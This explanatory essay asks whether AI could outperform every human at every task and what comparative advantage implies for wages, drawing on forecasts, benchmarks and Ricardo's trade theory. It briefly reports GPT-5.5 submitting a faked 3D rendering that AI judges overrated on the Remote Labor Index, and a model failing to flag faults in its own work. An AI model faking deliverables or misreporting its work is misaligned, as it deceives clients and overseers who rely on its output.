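# Whether AI could be better than every human at every task, and what would then become of human work

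## What is being claimed, and how close are today's systems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. For decades researchers compared their machines with people at one skill at a time, most famously chess. A much broader claim has since become common, that AI will be better than every human at every task, and the largest AI companies have made this their aim. *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay in business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, gave this as one meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the companies' usual name for their goal. Mollick thought most computer scientists considered such a machine possible but disagreed about when it would be built.

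Even if AI were better than every human at every task, human work would not necessarily become worthless. Many readers assume it would, because employers would have no reason to pay a person for work a machine does better. But the economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is worse at making everything. Readers who make this assumption also overlook what the machine costs to run, and they take "better at every task" to have one meaning, though the meaning differs between published versions of the claim.

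### Some vocabulary

A **task** is a piece of work that someone can score against a stated result. "Translate this ten-page lease into Polish without changing anyone's obligations" is a task, but "Look after the client" becomes one only when someone states what counts as doing it.

One worker has an **absolute advantage** over another if she produces more with the same time or resources. A translator who finishes ten pages a day has an absolute advantage over one who finishes six.

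**Opportunity cost** is what a worker or machine gives up by doing one task instead of the best alternative. Suppose the faster translator is also a lawyer who could sell a day of legal advice for $2,000. If she spends that day translating ten pages, her opportunity cost is $2,000, whatever the client pays for the translation.

**Compute** is the computing capacity that runs AI systems. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, and customers pay for it when they use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Claude Fable 5.2 writes, so a 700-token page costs just under three cents.

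A **copy** is one running instance of an AI model. A law firm that uses the same model to read 200 leases at once is running 200 copies. They all share the same parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

**Peak performance** is the best result a system reaches when cost and running time are barely limited. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports results for that model at its highest effort setting, where each task in the company's Intelligence Index took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. The model scored 65, the highest of 74 models, against a median of 40 for comparable models. It was also the most expensive of the 73 models ranked on cost. Its score is therefore much closer to peak performance than to what someone gets from a quick question.

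### Four versions of the claim

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The definition sets no limit on price, so a machine the size of a town that answered one question a year would qualify if its answers were good enough.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to disregard any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, as in jury service. The question was about feasibility, so a machine would count even if nobody had yet bought or permitted it.

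The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a higher standard. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" as AIs that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Elsewhere it describes the same milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is much narrower because it leaves out physical work such as plumbing and the manual part of surgery. The update also forecasts an earlier milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", with an unusually concrete test. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

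That test already compares the AI with a team, but some people compare it with a whole organisation. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. An AI that could beat each of a corporation's thousands of specialists separately might still not outperform all of them working together and dividing the labour.

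| Version | Whom the AI must beat | At which tasks | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all cognitive domains | Any |
| High-level machine intelligence in Grace and colleagues' survey | Human workers | Every task, ignoring any advantage of simply being human | Less than the human worker |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI in Lifland and colleagues | Top human experts | Virtually all tasks, in effect all white-collar work | No price in the short definition |
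| AI that outperforms large organisations | Thousands of people working together | Whatever the organisation produces | Usually unstated |

The cost column is the one that bears on wages, and only the survey definition gives a figure there that an employer could use. An AI that outperformed every accountant but cost a million dollars an hour would meet Bostrom's definition and leave accountants' pay roughly unchanged. Whether anything could fully satisfy the wording "every task" is a separate question, which the word "virtually" only partly avoids.

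Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a milder definition, which requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tks a person can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes the physical world, dealings with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### The state of the machines in December 2026

The best evidence for the claim comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months.

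As of October, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that the compute cost $100 to $1,000 per result. They also found that only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most of the work went into general proofs. The success rate of about one in eleven is better than it sounds, because no human expert had solved any of these problems.

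Scores on exams and programming tests have risen similarly, but leave more room for improvement. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. The coding company Cognition designed that test to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change, which is a stricter standard than whether the program runs.

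A high score can also come from something other than the ability the test is named for. The 2024 essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs with great success. It relied on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to avoid such problems by giving models work that they and their colleagues regularly do at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the researchers marked the results as they would mark a colleague's work. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two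 newest leaders, and none met the standard for an employee.

The Remote Labor Index is harder still, because it uses whole commissions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to audio production. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The newer Fable 5.2 has since made a large gain on the index, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

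The Center also tried replacing its human reviewers with AI judges, but scoring work properly can be nearly as hard as doing it, and the judges overrated the work of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked rendering of a 3D design, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the design file.

The models' weaknesses in such work are getting harder to name. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on the reading list. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", the second was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model flagged neither fault until he complained. Each repair then took minutes. Mollick considers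 Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by his modest definition, and he admits that he cannot always tell a weakness in the AI from his own failure to say what he wanted.

### Robots

People keep their clearest lead in physical work, though it is shrinking quickly. Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, has tracked five robot-control benchmarks since January 2025 (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). In November 2026 the best system completed 43% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. On precision tasks, the company had measured no progress for a year before the sudden improvement. Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks that testers set on real machines remain unsolved.

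The top two systems in Playground's ranking are general language models, ahead of every program designed specifically to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes how such a trial can work. A model controls a simulated humanoid and practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. It may keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice when it moves on to ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

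AI models that respond well to a situation in writing may handle it badly when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. In the simulation, they often misread their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not an ordinary accident rate, but the two settings can still be compared because the situations were the same.

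### Forecasts

Lifland and colleagues put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this the forecasters calculated that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that speed less than a 4% chance. Much of the forecast depends on a feedback loop in which faster research yields better AI, which speeds up research again. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

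Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a November 2026 debate for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. His date is later than the AI Futures Project's partly because full automation includes physical jobs such as plumbing. But they also disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, a deadline one year later than the project's.

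Recent experience supports those who forecast early dates, at least for software. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it even more. Company leaders had overestimated it slightly. Robotics, by contrast, has a history of forecasts that were too early. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 promised a robot for every household by 2020.

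In the 2023 round of Grace and colleagues' survey, which now looks dated, the researchers' average date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027, as One Useful Thing noted at the time. Other participants estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2116. The 69-year gap is still odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

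## Can anything be better than everyone at everything?

Taken literally, the claim that an AI is better than every human at every task is false, and will remain false whatever AI is built. A single task on which one person ties with the AI refutes it. Such tasks are easy to find, and though some are silly, each one requires a change in the wording. The reworded claim is much more modest than the one that makes people worry about their jobs.

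People in the AI industry tend to qualify their claims that AI will outperform humans. Shengjia Zhao was one of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Zhao added that the leading companies are on the verge of building AI that outdoes top human performers on "almost every metric of intelligence". "Almost" allows for exceptions, but a reader can't tell whether these are minor tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, or whole professions, such as nursing.

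### Tasks with a ceiling

Two players who make no mistakes at noughts and crosses always draw. Plenty of ten-year-olds can play it perfectly, so even the best conceivable AI can only tie with them. The same goes for spelling "necessary" or adding up a restaurant bill, since nobody can do either better than correctly. So the claim has to be that the AI does at least as well as the best person at every task, and better where there is room for improvement.

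How far an AI can surpass people at a task depends on whether we measure one piece of work or many. A child who can draw one game will probably blunder somewhere in ten thousand, so an AI that never blunders is better over the whole series. It might also finish the series in a second. Similarly, if an employer needs ten thousand correct invoices by Friday, an AI could do the job better than any person even if it can't improve on a single correct invoice.

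People are also bad at judging the limits of performance at a task. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is "actually any good at chess". He isn't compared with the best programs, and it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. Someone who had only watched grandmasters play each other might have thought that it was impossible to play much better than Carlsen.

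### Tasks built against one system

Any AI system S will fail at the task "Write the digit, 0 or 1, that S will not write," because whichever digit it writes is the wrong one. A person who sees S's answer can always succeed by writing the other digit, and even one who tosses a coin will succeed half the time.

A theorem about prediction works the same way. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, studied programs that guess each digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. He counted a program as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He proved that, even with unlimited computing time, memory and data, for every such program there is a sequence on which it guesses every digit wrong.

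The proof builds the sequence against the program, p. Run p to get its first guess, and make the first digit the opposite. Feed that digit to p, get the next guess, make the second digit the opposite of that, and carry on forever. In symbols:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₙ)

Suppose that p guesses 0 at the start and afterwards always guesses that the last digit will repeat.

| Digits so far | p's guess | Actual next digit |
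|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence alternates, and most children could continue it. A sequence that defeats a program never has to be much more complicated than the program itself. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence, K, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program p, plus a short instruction to flip its output, generates the defeating sequence ω. So K(ω) is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant that doesn't depend on p.

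Making p's guesses probabilistic doesn't help, because the sequence can always take the digit that p is less likely to pick, and p then does no better than a coin flip. Better hardware doesn't help either, since Legg already assumed unlimited hardware. Much the same result holds for programs that have to answer within a time limit, because flipping a digit takes almost no computation.

Legg also showed that for any level of complexity n, there is a program that eventually learns every sequence up to that level. It runs all the programs of length n or less side by side and follows one whose output matches the digits so far. But its own complexity has to be roughly n, so a program that learns a very wide range of sequences can't be simple. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor "universally reliable" if it eventually gets every computable pattern right, meaning every pattern that some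 program could generate. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor, but no computer can run it.

None of this gives people an advantage, since another machine can easily write the digit that S won't. If a program could in principle reproduce a person's guesses, then there is also a sequence that she would always get wrong, though nobody knows how to construct it. Alan Turing dealt with a similar objection in 1950, writing that a person who catches a machine out is superior only to "the one machine over which we have scored our petty triumph" (quoted in a comment on the forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*).

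So whoever lists the tasks has to choose them without reference to the system under test. People break this rule in practice as well as in philosophy. If a test designer keeps only the questions that today's best model gets wrong, a human lead on that test is weak evidence about other models or other questions.

### No free lunch

A broader objection is that nothing can be good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues base this on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems, which they summarise as showing that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem.

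The theorems show that all methods have the same average score when every possible problem gets equal weight. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s starts 0, 0, 0 and someone has to guess the next digit. If every possible sequence counts equally, half of those that start this way continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so a brilliant guesser is right exactly as often as someone flipping a coin.

The theorems do rule out a system that beats all others at every conceivable problem, but they don't show that people will keep an advantage at anything they care about. Almost all the problems the theorems average over have no usable pattern, and people are no better at those than machines are. An AI that beats people wherever experience is a good guide must lose to them somewhere else, but that includes problems nobody is paid to solve, where experience systematically misleads, as if bridges became more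 likely to collapse the more carefully engineers tested them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a good reason to specify which tasks the claim covers rather than define the goal as "anything computable". The argument is much weaker against a finite list, especially since, as they acknowledge, learning one task can help with another that has a similar structure.

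### What only one person knows

A woman may well remember what colour her grandmother's kitchen was. The most capable AI wouldn't know unless somebody had told it or shown it a photograph, and neither would the cleverest other person in the world. She can answer because she has information they lack, which has nothing to do with ability. A fair comparison would give the AI and the person the same information.

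A lot of ordinary work depends on information that exists only in somebody's head. A shop manager knows which supplier delivers late and which customer always pays in the end. If she wrote it all down, an AI might use it better than she does. Until then, she is the only one who can do the work well, and assuming that she and the AI have the same information ignores one of the reasons for employing her. How long her advantage lasts depends on how easily she can write down what she knows, and on whether she wants to.

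### Tasks that depend on who does them

A motorcycle is faster than any runner, but it can't win the women's 800 metres. An AI that has studied all the security footage may know better than anyone what happened in a robbery, but it can't give eyewitness testimony, because a witness is someone who was there and answers under oath for what she saw.

Grace and colleagues addressed this problem by telling the researchers they surveyed to ignore any advantage of simply being human, as in jury service. The rest of the task still counts, so a machine would have to weigh evidence better than a human juror does. More generally, we can score the result and disregard who produced it. For some tasks, such as giving away your daughter at her wedding, this leaves nothing to score. How much people will pay for such work depends on what customers want, which a test of ability doesn't measure.

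### Copying the machine's answer

Suppose that an AI is better than every radiologist, and that a radiologist may use it. She can submit its diagnosis as her own, so her best possible result is at least as good as the AI's. No AI can therefore be better than a person who uses the same AI perfectly. In practice, people sometimes overrule a machine when they shouldn't, and even a perfect user costs more than the AI alone because somebody has to pay for her time.

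This means the comparison has to be with unaided people. Lifland and colleagues make that explicit for AI research by comparing the AI with the best human researchers "with no AIs". The survey definition is looser. It requires "unaided machines" to do every task better and more cheaply than "human workers", but it doesn't require the workers to be unaided, so a very literal respondent could have answered "never".

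"Unaided" is vague about which tools the human must give up. Accountants rely on spreadsheets, so few people would be impressed if an AI beat an accountant who wasn't allowed to use one. It is more reasonable to take away only the AI, but this gets harder each year as AI becomes part of the search engines and office programs people already use.

### One system or many, one person or the best, and how much time

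"For every task, some AI beats everyone" is a weaker claim than "one AI beats everyone at every task." The weaker claim could be true if chess engines won at chess, translation programs at translation, and so on. The trick with the digit doesn't refute it, because a second system can write the digit that the first won't. An engineer could partly remove the difference between the claims by putting all the specialists behind one program that passes each task to the right one, but the result would be a single system, and there would be a digit that it won't write. An employer who wants the work done has little reason to care how many programs do it.

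The answer depends on whom the AI has to beat. An AI that came second to the top specialist in every field would lose to somebody at every task. But compared with any one person, it would win at everything except her own speciality, because nobody is both the best surgeon and the best tax lawyer. "Better than every human at every task" requires the AI to beat the best person at each task, while "better than any human" could easily mean a comparison with one person at a time. A whole team would be even harder to beat.

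Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, has argued that the human brain is "extremely general" because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, and Elon Musk agreed. If that's right, a person with unlimited time and paper could work through an AI's calculations by hand and reach the same answer, which would be another tie. But if the AI took a trillion steps to produce each word and the person did one step a second, each word would take the person more than 30,000 years. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, so the claim that an AI is better than everyone at everything has no clear meaning until somebody sets limits on the time and other resources that the person and the AI can use.

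### Tasks or occupations

Anyone who lists tasks also has to decide how to divide up the work, and the survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that this choice can move a forecast by decades. In every round, the forecast date for automating every task has differed from the date for automating every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

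| Round | Even odds for every task by | Even odds for every occupation by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's day may have made full automation seem further off. The difference in wording may also have mattered, because respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the task question. Some respondents may have considered physical work when they pictured an occupation but not when they answered the task question, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the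 machines, although they were instructed not to.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the questions about tasks and occupations as versions of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worries that separate results let readers pick the one they prefer. Of 20 papers that cited the survey, seven reported a date from the separate results: six gave only the earlier one, for tasks, and one gave both. The two sets of answers differ even without averaging. When asked how many years it would take to reach even odds, the median respondent gave 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. Opinion on occupations was also polarised, with one large group thinking full automation by 2100 almost impossible and another almost certain.

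Pooling makes sense if everyone was answering the same question, but they may not have been. Jobs include work that no list of tasks mentions. A list of a surgeon's tasks might include reading scans, cutting and stitching, but not noticing that a patient is frightened and hasn't understood what she is about to sign. The two dates should coincide if "every task" means everything a surgeon does, but if people think of a list when they hear "tasks", a machine could do everything on the list and still be unable to do the job.

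A small change in the share of tasks that AI must be able to do can greatly change a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave even odds that AI could do 90% of them in 25 years and 99% in 50. The respondents thus expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Two people who agree on everything else may therefore give dates decades apart if one is forecasting AI that can do "virtually all" tasks and the other AI that can do "all" of them.

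Experts also don't know which tasks will come last. The 2023 respondents expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new house and 27 before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They most often named computing and mathematical occupations as the last that would be automated. Three years later, AI was already solving well-known open problems in mathematics.

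A newer round of the survey exists. In July 2025 Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the 2024 results "should be out soon". But in January 2026 AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, listed nothing later than the 2023 results on its blog.

### Is general superiority the wrong idea?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather drop the whole idea than repair it. They argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as walking, seeing and planning. People are poor at chess and can't echolocate as well as many animals. On this view, people believe their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

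They then test seven definitions of AGI and reject them all. They think a definition covering every computable environment is not feasible, and that one covering only what people can do contradicts itself, because people are not general. OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is hard to assess because testers would have to measure performance on an ever-growing set of tasks.

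Most of this is an objection to the word "general", which the claim about beating people doesn't need. If people are as narrow as Goldfeder and colleagues think, the claim is easier to satisfy, because the AI has fewer things to beat them at. Their proposed goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. The paper's abstract limits the human tasks to "anything important that we can do" but leaves open what counts as important, so this goal also requires someone to list the tasks.

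The word "learn" in their definition matters, though. An AI that needed a month of training to outdo a bookkeeper might meet the definition, but it wouldn't yet be better than her on the day she resigned. They propose measuring how quickly an AI picks up new skills, which would be useful for an employer to know and which a list of scores doesn't show.

They also predict that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones, so predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to different systems. Their best example is AlphaFold, which was built to predict the shapes of proteins and set a new standard of accuracy. In robotics, however, general language models recently topped a ranking that includes programs designed specifically to control robots. Whether the best AI is specialized or general makes little difference to a worker it outperforms.

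A related complaint is that it makes no sense to put people and AI on a single scale of intelligence. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269 but could also write Python and dozens of human languages. No person has ever had such a mixture of abilities. A commenter adds that the problem isn't specific to AI, since a chimpanzee would beat an athlete at planning a route through the treetops.

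They are right about the line, but an AI can be better at everything without one. A single scale is necessary only when each side wins at something, because someone then has to decide how much chess counts against ordering pizza. If the AI wins at every item on the list, the weights make no difference. Suppose the best person scores 100 on each of three tasks and the AI scores 400, 130 and 101. The AI's abilities are extremely uneven, and it is still ahead of everybody. Another commenter made this point by asking how long it would be before AI was out of sight of experts at one thing and "merely far above them" at another. The author's remaining objection was only that one line would still describe this badly. (The example of the 269 words has not lasted. A reader who tried it on another model, OpenAI's o3, got the right number.)

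There is some evidence that the low scores do rise with the high ones. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how AI performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI would suddenly master narrow groups of tasks without improving at the rest. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

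This supports the reply to the critics, but success here means "minimally sufficient quality", which is far below the quality of the best person's work. An AI that usually succeeds at single tasks can also fail often at a whole job. If a job consists of 20 tasks and an AI has a 97% chance of succeeding at each, it completes all 20 only 54% of the time, assuming that its failures are independent and nobody corrects them.

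### A claim that could be true

With these repairs, the claim becomes something like this:

> On a stated set of tasks, the AI does at least as well as the best unaided person who has the same information, and better where a higher score is possible. The tasks are scored by their results and have a stated budget of time and money.

It is logically possible for an AI to be better than every human at every task in a given set. This has been true for years if the set contains only chess. It may become true for the set of everything people do at work, and researchers can argue about the date while meaning the same thing by the claim.

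The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must outperform an employee at the 90th percentile of the profession, as measured in 2025, and may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expected date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

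This is an easier target than the Top-Expert-Dominating AI of Lifland and colleagues, because it allows more exceptions and the AI doesn't have to beat the very best. Yet the panel's date is more than 20 years later than the one Lifland and colleagues consider plausible. The price limit and the wait for a majority of the panel may explain a little of the gap, but most of it probably reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. The panel seems to underestimate that speed. While the survey was still open, an AI model completed software tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours, with 80% success. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd found that AI experts had also tended to underestimate progress over the preceding 18 months.

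Even if the repaired claim came true for a very long list of tasks, it would leave out:

- work that isn't on the list, including jobs that don't exist yet and the business of deciding what is worth doing in the first place;
- work whose result nobody knows how to score, such as being a good mentor to a colleague;
- whatever people know and haven't told the machine;
- work that customers want from a person;
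- what people can do with AI, or with each other;
- tasks on which the AI would win only by going over budget;
- what else the AI could be doing. The claim compares the AI with a person on one task at a time, so it concerns absolute advantage only. An employer with a limited number of AI copies also has to consider their opportunity cost, and may do better to give a task to the person who is worse at it.

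## Why would anyone hire a person who is worse at everything?

Hiring the worse worker can make sense because it frees the better one for something more valuable. David Ricardo showed this in a footnote that the Mises Institute reprints. Two men can make both shoes and hats, and one is better at both, by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. Suppose the weaker man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a month, so the better man can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. If the better man makes 18 hats, he gives up 20 pairs of shoes. If the weaker man makes those 18 hats instead, he gives up only 18 pairs, so together they end up with the same number of hats and two more pairs of shoes.

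The weaker man is worse at making hats but has a **comparative advantage** in them, meaning that his opportunity cost of making them is lower. Each of two workers has a comparative advantage in something unless one beats the other by exactly the same factor at every task.

Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, used the same reasoning to explain trade between countries. In his example, England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal can make the same amount of cloth with 90 men and the same amount of wine with 80. Portugal is better at both, but if it trades its wine for English cloth, it gets the cloth for the labour of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets the wine for the labour of 100 instead of 120.

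People who apply this example to AI often leave out one of its conditions. Ricardo assumed that most English capital would stay in England because its owners were wary of foreign governments and laws. If capital moved freely, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off with both goods made in Portugal. An employer choosing between a person and an AI faces no such barrier and can quickly move money from wages to compute. So a person with a comparative advantage will be hired only if she is also cheap.

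Charles Babbage, who designed an early mechanical computer, thought that a man who could earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles was wasted on turning a wheel, because someone else would do that for sixpence a day (Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). The wheel-turner gets a job, but at no more than a sixteenth of the needle temperer's pay.

### The hiring rule

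Suppose that in an hour an AI can write either 100 units of code or 20 letters, and a person can write either one unit of code or one letter. The AI is 100 times better at code and 20 times better at letters. In the time the AI takes to write a letter, it could write five units of code. If the person spends an hour writing that letter instead, the firm gains five units of code, compared with one if she spends the hour coding.

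Whether the firm hires her depends on her wage, w, and on the compute price, c, which is what it costs to run one copy of the AI for an hour. Call her hourly output at task j L(j), and the AI's A(j). One unit of the work then costs w/L(j) if she does it and c/A(j) if the AI does it, so the firm should give her the task when

w/L(j) < c/A(j)

Multiplying both sides by L(j) shows that her wage has to be below c × L(j)/A(j). She needs only one task for which this is true. The most that an employer would pay her, the **wage ceiling**, is therefore

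wage ceiling = c × the largest value of L(j)/A(j) over all tasks

In the example, the largest ratio is the one for letters, 1/20.

| Compute price per hour | AI's cost per unit of code | AI's cost per letter | Wage ceiling per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $4 | $20 | $20 |
| $1 | 1 cent | 5 cents | 5 cents |

In both rows, she writes letters of the same quality at the same speed. She has a comparative advantage in letters in both, and the firm gains five units of code from each hour she spends on them. But the firm would pay her at most $20 an hour in one row and at most five cents in the other. Comparative advantage guarantees that some division of the work produces more than if she stayed idle, but it doesn't guarantee her any particular wage.

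A 2026 explainer by Econlib is fairly optimistic about human work, but it also concedes that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains. It cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's skills. It also cites an estimate that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, which makes a fall from $400 to $1 more plausible.

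*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) derives a version of the rule in a model of how people and AIs form firms. In one example with 100 tasks, people produce 100 units an hour at every task, while the AI produces 200 at half of them and 10 at the rest. Firms split the work between people and the AI if the wage is between half and ten times the compute price. At lower wages people are cheaper for every task, and at higher wages the AI is.

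The actual wage can be lower than the ceiling. If more people want to write letters than there are letters to write, some will have to code instead. When the compute price is $400, an hour of their coding is worth only $4. Employers could then offer the letter writers little more than $4 an hour, since any of the coders would gladly take their place.

A lower wage also needn't make her poorer in every respect. If firms sell the AI's work at cost, an hour at the wage ceiling buys her one letter, or five units of code, at either compute price. Someone who wanted only things that AI makes would lose nothing when the wage fell from $20 to 5 cents. But she also needs housing and food, which depend on land and energy, and there is no reason to expect these to become 400 times cheaper because compute has.

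### When the gain is too small for a job

Suppose she needs $8 an hour to live on. Her wage ceiling is a twentieth of the compute price, so compute has to cost at least $160 an hour before any employer would pay her that much. If compute costs less, she still has a comparative advantage in letters, but her wage would be too low to live on.

People need enough pay to stay alive, which one commenter on the forum post *What about the horses* calls a "biologically-imposed minimum wage". If a person needs 100 watts to stay alive and a more capable AI needs 10, an employer could use the same energy to feed the person or run ten AIs. Another commenter quotes an objection that this is a cost, not a minimum wage. That's correct, but the distinction doesn't help someone whose pay won't cover food.

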